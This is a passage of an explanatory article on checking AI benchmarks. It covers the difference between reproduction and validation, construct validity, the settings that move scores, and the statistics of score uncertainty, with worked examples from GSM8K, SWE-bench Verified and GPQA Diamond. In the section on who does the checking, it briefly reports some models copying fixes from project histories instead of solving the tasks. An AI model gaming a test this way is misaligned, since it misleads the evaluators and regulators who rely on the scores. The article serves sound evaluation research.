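# Independent replication and validation of AI benchmarks

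## What a benchmark is and what checking one involves

An AI benchmark is a standardised test made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers use the scores to compare models and follow progress, and regulators have begun to use them too. The word comes from land surveying. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) recounts that surveyors used a groove in a fixed surface to support a levelling rod, and measured other elevations from that mark. Elevation is simple to measure, but people who look up an AI benchmark score usually want to know something vaguer, such as whether a model can reason, which nobody can observe directly.

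*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, which is the ability or tendency of interest, such as reasoning or bias. Psychologists call this a "construct". The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer short word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it is identical to the stored one.

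One of the sample problems in that paper asks how many sodas are left after a party. Tina buys three 12-packs for six people, including herself. Half of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. Together they drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36, which leaves 14. The solution printed with the problem mistakenly adds another 3 to the total consumed and arrives at 11, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain errors serious enough to break them, so an error like this does not invalidate GSM8K, but it does show that a score depends on the answer key and the rest of the grading process as well as on the model's answer.

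A single question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the stored answers that count as correct make up the answer key. The grader decides whether an answer counts. Here it is exact match, but other benchmarks use a set of software tests, a human or another model. The harness is the software that gives items, prompts and tools to a model and records its answers. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, for instance by editing files and running programs, people also call the harness a scaffold. Any of these parts can go wrong even when the model performs well. Exact match also gives full credit when a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues noted sometimes happens.

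### Four benchmarks that recur

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems that people wrote for OpenAI. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. About 1,000 form the test set, and the rest are for training.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is much broader. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The score is accuracy, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8 percent, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they call an educated guess.

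SWE-bench Verified tests programming. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 resolved "issues" (mostly bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. Later, 93 software developers helped screen the collection for unfair items, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 that passed this screening. A model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and must produce a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) determine whether the patch succeeds. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on properly repaired code, while others check that the patch has broken nothing else. The reference solution, called the "gold patch", is the human fix that the project adopted.

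BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability. In one item, the new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The options are the two organisers and some wording of "unknown", and "unknown" is correct because the text gives no clue. A longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

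### Rerunning a test and validating it

Checking a benchmark can involve several different things, and researchers don't agree on what to call them. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the same experimental set-up, and replicable when a different team gets it with a different set-up, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, instead calls work replicable if it uses new data and "robust" if it applies a new analysis to the old data. Some authors swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". One definition surveyed in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) reads "Reproducibility requires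 changes; replicability avoids them."

The Association's usage is more convenient for benchmarks. Under it, reproduction means running the same benchmark on the same model to see whether the score matches the published one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, did this with SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its staff reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. They were testing their own harness, not OpenAI's honesty, but agreement between two separate set-ups is some evidence that both are sound.

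Replication tests a published finding with new items, new models or new graders. Bean and colleagues mention that performance dropped significantly on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K. They think the likely cause is contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's items or answers during training. Rerunning the original items would not have revealed the drop.

Reanalysis draws new conclusions from existing scores or answers, so it doesn't require running a model. Large collections of this data are now public. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, reanalyses the right-or-wrong records of 4,272 models on 13,232 MMLU items, all from an archived leaderboard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each AI model together, also needs records this detailed, because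 an overall percentage doesn't show which items a model got wrong.

Validating a benchmark means checking whether its scores support the claims people make with them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A plausible reason is that picking "unknown" when a passage leaves the matter open takes careful reading, and a model may do well at that however it behaves otherwise. BBQ scores could therefore be perfectly reproducible and still be poor evidence about bias.

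### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference using a person's height. They write each measurement as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error on the n-th attempt. With an unbiased ruler, the errors scatter around zero, and the average of many attempts approaches the true height. Research they cite found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do it more often and by more. If somebody adds the same amount $b$ every time, the average approaches $h + b$, and further repetition makes that average more stable without correcting it.

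Benchmark scores contain both kinds of error. Models often choose their words partly at random, so two runs can give different scores, and averaging over several runs helps. Averaging does not help with the question about Tina's sodas, where a correct answer loses the point every time. If 2 percent of GSM8K's stored answers were wrong in this way, a flawless model would score about 98 percent in every run and in every laboratory. Human or AI graders can also agree with one another and be wrong, though researchers often report their agreement as a mark of quality. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) considers a panel that agrees perfectly about an agent's conversations with badly simulated users, and concludes that "[a]greement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Reliability is still worth having first, because a score that varies by five points between runs cannot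 support a claim about a two-point lead.

The general term for the second property is construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. The evidence for it goes by several names.

- Content validity is a matter of coverage: whether the items represent the whole phenomenon or only the part that is easy to test.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same phenomenon.
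- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different phenomena, which is where BBQ accuracy gets into trouble.
- Criterion validity is how well a score tracks an outcome outside the test that people care about, for instance whether a project's maintainers would accept the code that a model writes.
- Ecological validity is how closely the tasks and conditions of the test resemble those in which people will use the model.

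Authors also define these terms slightly differently. Bean and colleagues group criterion validity with comparisons between tests, whereas Caban reserves it for comparisons with external measures. Government evaluators tend to use "external validity" when they ask whether test results carry over to real conditions. The distinctions matter because evidence for one kind of validity cannot replace evidence for another. A programming benchmark that uses real bug reports can closely resemble a programmer's work but predict little about which model programmers find useful, while an artificial puzzle can predict this rather well.

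### What rests on the scores

Benchmark scores feed into decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which OpenAI tracks catastrophic risks from its own models. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench under that policy as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of risk from models acting autonomously. It screened the benchmark's items because it had found that faulty ones made models look weaker than they were. When a test is meant to detect a dangerous ability, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

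Whether benchmarks are valid and reproducible used to concern mainly researchers, but it now matters in law too. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, list where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks. Benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing a "systemic risk" and whether systems in high-risk uses are accurate, robust and secure enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) points out.

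Customers and the public mostly see benchmarks in announcements of new models. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases. If that score mainly reflects reasoning, readers learn very little about bias from those announcements.

### Who does the checking

Much of the published work comes from universities. Bean and colleagues, for example, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Independent evaluators do more of the routine rerunning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 of 500 items it could validate on its own machines, and labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its model rankings after finding that some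 models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories instead of solving the tasks.

Governments came to this later, and much of what they produce is guidance for other people's tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted its own practices, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has also published a statistical report that uses results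 from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks to show how evaluators could state the uncertainty of a score more precisely. In August 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, as Bordoloi reported in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

Finally, the companies that build models check the benchmarks on which they compete. OpenAI has audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and withdrawn its support for both. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its staff also tested whether models from Anthropic and Google, and one of OpenAI's own, had memorized the gold patches. Laboratories have the money and engineers for work on this scale, but they also have a stake in which tests the field treats as authoritative. OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench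 Verified, so its audit of that benchmark was not strictly independent. Such an audit can still produce good evidence, which is easier to trust when the company publishes the faulty items for others to examine.

### The order of the checks

The checks build on one another, so they have a rough order. The first is to write down what the score is supposed to show, because without a claim there is nothing to test. The next is to rerun the published scores. Once those can be reproduced, it makes sense to read the questions, the answer key and the grader's decisions. Sound items can still mislead if models saw them in training. They can also stop being informative through saturation, when the best models all score near the ceiling and can't be told apart. A benchmark that passes these checks is ready to be compared with other benchmarks, a step where safety tests raise their own difficulties,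 and then with results outside the test. Desai and colleagues remark that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly tested for construct validity. This is partly because of what researchers are rewarded for, which proposed rules for reporting, correcting and retiring benchmarks are meant to change.

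## Writing down what the score is supposed to show

A benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, so checking it starts with the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Somebody might conclude from this that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The result supports the textbook claim fairly well and the claim about human experts hardly at all. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

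A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support the narrowest claim, that a model can answer questions of this kind in these three sciences, it is almost enough to check that the questions cover the fields properly. The broader claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as on real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA contains no such comparison. The broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, requires all the kinds of evidence described earlier, plus a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological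 network, and Salaudeen and colleagues think that AI evaluation mostly lacks one.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had made a more sweeping version of the argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, but is divided into arbitrary rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall". They saw the same arbitrariness in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers treated these as tests of general vision and general language understanding, but the tasks were largely whatever the builders had available. Raji and colleagues concluded that no dataset can adequately measure a general ability, though they did not deny that benchmarks are useful. Salaudeen and colleagues take the milder view that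 a benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. This is more helpful to somebody checking an existing benchmark, who can then work out which claims its scores might support.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic as a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ for the assumptions the conclusion requires in addition to the scores. Even the conclusion that a model would score about the same on new items of the same kind rests on assumptions. That conclusion is safe if the model is independent of the test items (for instance, it has not trained on them), the items are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Concluding that the model would do as well on other tests of the same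 task, or at the task in general, takes further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion, listing its assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. This may take several rounds.

### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels in getting from a word like "reasoning" or "bias" to a number, adapted from the work of the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything that people understand by the word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which must connect the word to things that somebody could observe. The measurement instruments are the practical means of observing them, such as guidelines for human annotators and rules for scoring. Applying the instruments produces the measurements, which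 for a benchmark are the scores.

The running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Research in linguistics and psychology suggests patterns that mark such text, such as likening a group to animals or a disease. The evaluator can then define the amount of demeaning text in a model's answer as the number of times these patterns occur. Before measuring anything, the evaluator still has to decide who will count the patterns (linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers), write guidelines for them and choose a sample of the model's answers.

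Separating the levels helps people see what kind of mistake they have found. A disabled reader might object that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". That omission is a fault in the definition, and the reader can spot it without knowing how to program. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the total, the fault is in the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues argue that benchmark authors often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks about stereotypes, gave only broad definitions, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Mathematics benchmarks do somewhat better, but MATH relates mathematical reasoning to problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath relates it to the contributions AI might make to mathematical research. Two developers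 who both announce progress in "mathematical reasoning" could therefore mean quite different things.

### What benchmark papers write down

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this appears in benchmark papers. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to cut the set to 522, mostly by discarding articles that introduced no benchmark. On a trial sample of 50 articles, the model wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged. Twenty-nine expert reviewers went through the 522, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

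To see how far the answers depended on the reviewer, two people independently read 46 of the articles. The measure of agreement was the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of articles on which the two reviewers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that would result from picking answers at random. The average over 30 questions was .524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate, but it varied enormously.

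| What reviewers recorded | Share of articles | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | .073 |
| Definition is contested (where there is one) | 47.8% | .317 |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | .305 |
| Compares results with other benchmarks | 35.2% | .220 |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% | .610 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
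| Makes claims that fit its own definition | 96% | .854 |

The best-known figures are among the least reliable. The two reviewers agreed on whether an article defines its phenomenon only 53.7 percent of the time. Two people who each said "yes" at random to 78 percent of the articles would have agreed about 66 percent of the time. The finding that 78.2 percent of articles define their phenomenon is therefore rough. If two experts can't agree on whether an article contains a definition, the definition is probably not very clear. The figure for contested definitions is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues' appendix counts 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which makes the contested share slightly more than half instead of slightly less, so "about half" seems safe.

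Reviewers found, with high agreement, that nearly all articles kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions (last row of the table). Perhaps the overclaiming happens mostly later, when other people cite the scores, though almost any claim fits within a vague enough definition. GSM8K fits the first explanation. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics questions, and object only when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

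A review like this can show what authors leave out of their papers, but not how many of the 445 benchmarks are invalid, because the reviewers judged the articles and did not audit the items or answer keys. A benchmark may work better or worse than its paper suggests, and even one with an excellent definition may have a broken answer key. The review also excludes tests that companies release without peer review, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

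For their meta-review, Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed references and citations to about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they selected the studies for being critical, their collection cannot show how common any fault is, but it is a good source of cases. In one case, a model identified collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy by recognising the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. The accuracy figure was correct, but it measured how well the model found drains rather than how well it could diagnose a collapsed lung.

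### An example: "resolves real software issues"

Suppose a developer reports a high score on SWE-bench Verified and claims that its model "resolves real software issues". Much of this claim is fair, because users of real projects reported the issues and the maintainers accepted the reference fixes. A model also has to navigate a large codebase, which older programming tests did not require.

The difficulty is to say which issues the 500 items represent. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, suggest phrasing every measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the amount is the share of issues that the model resolves, but the population is much narrower than "real software issues". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch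 AI, went through the contents:

- The annotators who screened the items estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39 percent of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 percent. They put only three of the 500 above four hours.
- Bug fixes make up 87 percent, new features 9 percent and reorganisation of existing code 4 percent.
- Nearly half the items come from one project, the web framework Django, and five of the twelve projects supply over 80 percent.
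- Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to be conclusive, and the reference patches in that group change five lines of code on average, which does suggest small jobs.

This narrowness is largely a by-product of quality control. SWE-bench included only fixes that came with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and annotators then removed issues with unclear descriptions. Both steps made the grading fairer, but they also made the tasks less like ordinary engineering work, in which requests are often vague and somebody has to work out what the customer wants.

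The other words in the claim need qualifying too. "Resolves" means the patch passes the selected tests, and Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing patches broke other parts of the program. "The model" means the model together with its harness. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 23 percent to 33.2 percent when evaluators switched scaffolds.

After these corrections, several narrower claims survive:

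- With a named harness, the model can write patches that pass the tests for a stated share of small, clearly described issues, mostly bugs, in popular open-source Python projects.
- With the same harness, it can use tools to search and edit a large existing codebase.
- If its score is close to the ceiling, it can probably fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help. Brand and Denain would count such a score as strong evidence of this.

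All three also assume that the model is not recalling fixes it saw in training, a serious worry with public code. The score is weak evidence of whether a model can design systems, work in other programming languages or handle a company's private code. A model may well be able to do these things, but other evidence is needed to show it.

### Ranking models without a theory

Somebody who only wants to know which of two models is better may see little point in all this. Wallach and colleagues have often heard a similar objection, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work" and everyone uses them.

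The history of ImageNet supports the objection. Researchers who rebuilt the test set with new photographs found that models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse but ranked in the same order. Another team tested 16 models on other image-classification tasks and found nearly the same order. The rankings held even though roughly a fifth of the original images could plausibly carry more than one label. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings mostly carry over to other settings, though accuracy figures do not, and that the rankings are enough to track engineering progress. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that if Olympiad scores reliably predicted scores on college linear algebra, people could use them for that purpose without agreeing on what "mathematical reasoning" is.

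But "model A is better than model B" is also a claim, and it doesn't always hold. Researchers could trust it for ImageNet because they had tested it on other data. The blogger shash42 points out in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a model may rank higher because it uses shortcuts more, without being better at the intended task. At least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, can be answered correctly without the image. A model that is good at guessing from the text could therefore score higher than one that is better at reading images.

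Sometimes a ranking is partly due to chance. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers submitted models that predicted how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

ImageNet is also an unusually favourable case, because people broadly agree on what classifying an image involves. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that claims about a language model's theory of mind or legal reasoning do need a theory of that ability, as well as evidence that the test fits it. Some decisions also depend on how capable a model is, regardless of its rank. A regulator cannot learn from a ranking whether the best model, or even the worst, can do something dangerous.

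## Rerunning the published scores

Someone else can test a claim that names its model, harness and items, and the obvious first step is to run the benchmark again. Even a multiple-choice benchmark leaves the evaluator with many decisions. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, has fixed questions and answer options, so the evaluator only has to write the surrounding instructions and choose how the model generates its reply. Epoch AI compared four common programs for running it and found that each did so differently. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and some specify the wording of the reply's last line. The default temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, ranges from 0 to 1.

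### What to hold fixed

To reproduce a score, an evaluator needs to match the original run's model version, provider (the company whose computers run the model), prompt, sampling settings such as temperature, harness, tools, token budget, items and grader. The model version should include the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before answering. The token budget limits how many tokens (words and pieces of words) the model can read and write. The evaluator then runs the test several times, since a single run may score high by chance.

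Some of these settings matter more than others. Epoch AI measured some of the effects itself and collected others from developers. The figure for missing items comes from Epoch AI's work on SWE-bench Verified.

| Setting | How far it can move a score |
|---|---|
| Provider | Differences for every open model tested on GPQA Diamond |
| Interface for sending requests to the model | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI's figure); 23 points on tau-bench (MiniMax's figure) |
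| Prompt and temperature | 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, about as much as repeated runs vary |
| Harness, including its tools | On SWE-bench Verified, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Token budget | No single figure; gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond |
| Items | At most 3.2 points if 16 of 500 are missing; 0.1 in the one case checked |
| Grader | "Sizable" where a second model plays a part, but no figure |

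In tau-bench, a second model plays a customer the tested model has to deal with, so the choice of second model also affects the score. The computer environment an agent works in usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat.

The provider matters mainly for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts and averaged four runs. Some hosts rejected requests because there were too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. At one host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't do for its published scores, so the results partly reflect how reliable each host was. Hosts also served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, which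 is a problem because evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible.

Epoch AI says in one passage that the harness has the biggest influence on a score, and in another that the provider does. Both claims may be right, but for different tests. A harness does little in a multiple-choice test, while an agent that edits files depends on it at every step.

### How much of a difference is chance

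Suppose a model solves 80 percent of 500 items. If the benchmark's authors had happened to choose 500 other items of the same kind, the score would have come out slightly different. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

The standard error of a benchmark score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of items solved and $n$ is the number of items. For a score of 80 percent on about 500 items, it is 1.8 percentage points. About 95 percent of the time, a score lands within two standard errors of the value that an endless supply of similar items would give, so the 80 percent is uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction. With only the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error at the same score would be 2.8 points.

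The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors as if each had taken a separate test. For two models near 80 percent, this gives $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5$ points. But if both models took the same test, an unusually hard selection of items lowered both scores, and the calculation ignores this. A paired comparison looks at each item in turn. Suppose models A and B produced these results:

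| | B solves the item | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves the item** | 376 | 30 |
| **A fails** | 18 | 76 |

A scores 81.2 percent and B 78.8 percent, a gap of 2.4 points. The models had the same result on 452 items, which contribute nothing to the gap. Its standard error depends mostly on the other 48. With $b = 30$ items that only A solved and $c = 18$ that only B solved,

$$SE_{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{48 - \frac{144}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

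or 1.4 points instead of 2.5. The lead is now 1.7 standard errors, whereas the unpaired calculation made it slightly less than one. That is still short of the usual threshold of about two, so the results favour A without settling the question. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.0 and A's lead would clear the threshold. A paired comparison requires the result for every item, which is one reason why researchers have proposed shared formats for publishing results.

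Both formulas assume that the items are independent. In a reading test with five questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. If each group has $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. For 100 passages with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 1.5, so a standard error of 1.8 points becomes 2.7.

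SWE-bench Verified, which takes nearly half its items from Django, is a harder case because whether to account for the grouping of items by project depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to know how well a model repairs the benchmark's twelve projects can ignore the grouping. For a claim about Python projects in general, the number of projects matters as well as the number of items, and twelve is a small sample.

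Repeating the run reduces a different kind of chance, the randomness in the model's own answers. If the model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the evaluator averages $R$ runs, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{R}\right)}$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of items and the second from the randomness of the answers. More runs shrink only the second term. If the two terms are 0.12 and 0.04 for the 500-item test, the standard error is 1.8 points with one run and 1.6 with four. It can't fall below 1.5 with any number of runs, so more runs are a poor substitute for more items.

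For a reproduction, the second term is the relevant one, because the rerun uses the same items as the original and luck in choosing them cancels out. In this example, the difference between two single runs of the same model would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the scores differed by four points, the evaluator should suspect that the set-up had changed.

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two kinds of prompt. Averaging three runs instead of using one reduced the standard error by only about 5 percent. They describe the error as falling roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of runs, but that would have meant a 42 percent reduction. A small reduction makes more sense if most of the uncertainty comes from the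 choice of problems.

Rankings benefited more from repetition. Of the 12 rankings from a single run, 10 ordered at least one pair of models differently from the three-run ranking. This is a strict criterion, because eight models make 28 pairs and a single swap between two models with nearly equal scores counts as a difference. When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues went from one run to three, no model's comparison with Grok-4, the overall leader, gained or lost statistical significance. A single run can therefore be enough to establish a large gap, but it is unreliable for ordering models with similar scores.

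### Scores that came back

Epoch AI checked whether developers inflate their own scores on GPQA Diamond. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the self-reported score with its own.

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI's run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
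| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. (Mistral had published no score for its model, so the comparison uses a third-party score that the company endorsed.) The test was lenient, though. With standard errors of this size, only a gap of about 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant, so a developer could have added two points to its score without being detected. The standard errors are also roughly what the choice of 198 questions would produce, even though both sides used the same questions.

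Six of the eight self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. This is weak evidence of inflation, since eight coin tosses give six or more heads about 14 percent of the time. The average excess is only 0.7 points, so large inflation is unlikely for these models on this benchmark. However, GPQA Diamond is easy to run, and scores are harder to reproduce when the model needs tools.

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for some home computers, solved 53.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified at medium reasoning effort and 60.7 percent at high. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found no independent reproduction of the model's scores with tools, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness. The larger gpt-oss-120b had a published score of 62.4 percent but only 26 percent on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness.

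Logs from the leaderboard run showed that the model had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness did not provide it. Mavrin inferred that the model had learned to call this tool in training and looked for others it had learned to use. One step was to prompt gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools and record which ones it tried to call. The model's written answers mentioned more than 170 tool names, most of them invented, so Mavrin checked them against the calls the model had actually made. Once the harness defined the tool for listing files, the model used it for 99 percent of prompts that asked it to explore a project, up from 29 percent.

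Mavrin also wrote a harness that exchanges messages with the model in the format it was trained on, because converting them to the more common format may distort the output. With both changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 53.3 percent at medium effort and 60.4 percent at high, almost matching OpenAI's figures. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 91.7 percent with tools, while OpenAI reported 90.4.

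This is good evidence that OpenAI's scores were genuine, though the match is less precise than it looks. The 60.4 percent score has a 95 percent confidence interval of 56.2 to 64.8. In the high-effort runs, Mavrin also retried any attempt that overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) until the agent produced a final message, so some items got more than one attempt. Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so the final scores don't show how much each contributed. If OpenAI had published its harness, Mavrin could have avoided most of this work.

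### Gains that disappeared

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had less success reproducing published results. They retested small models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning after further training. One common test was AIME'24, which consists of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

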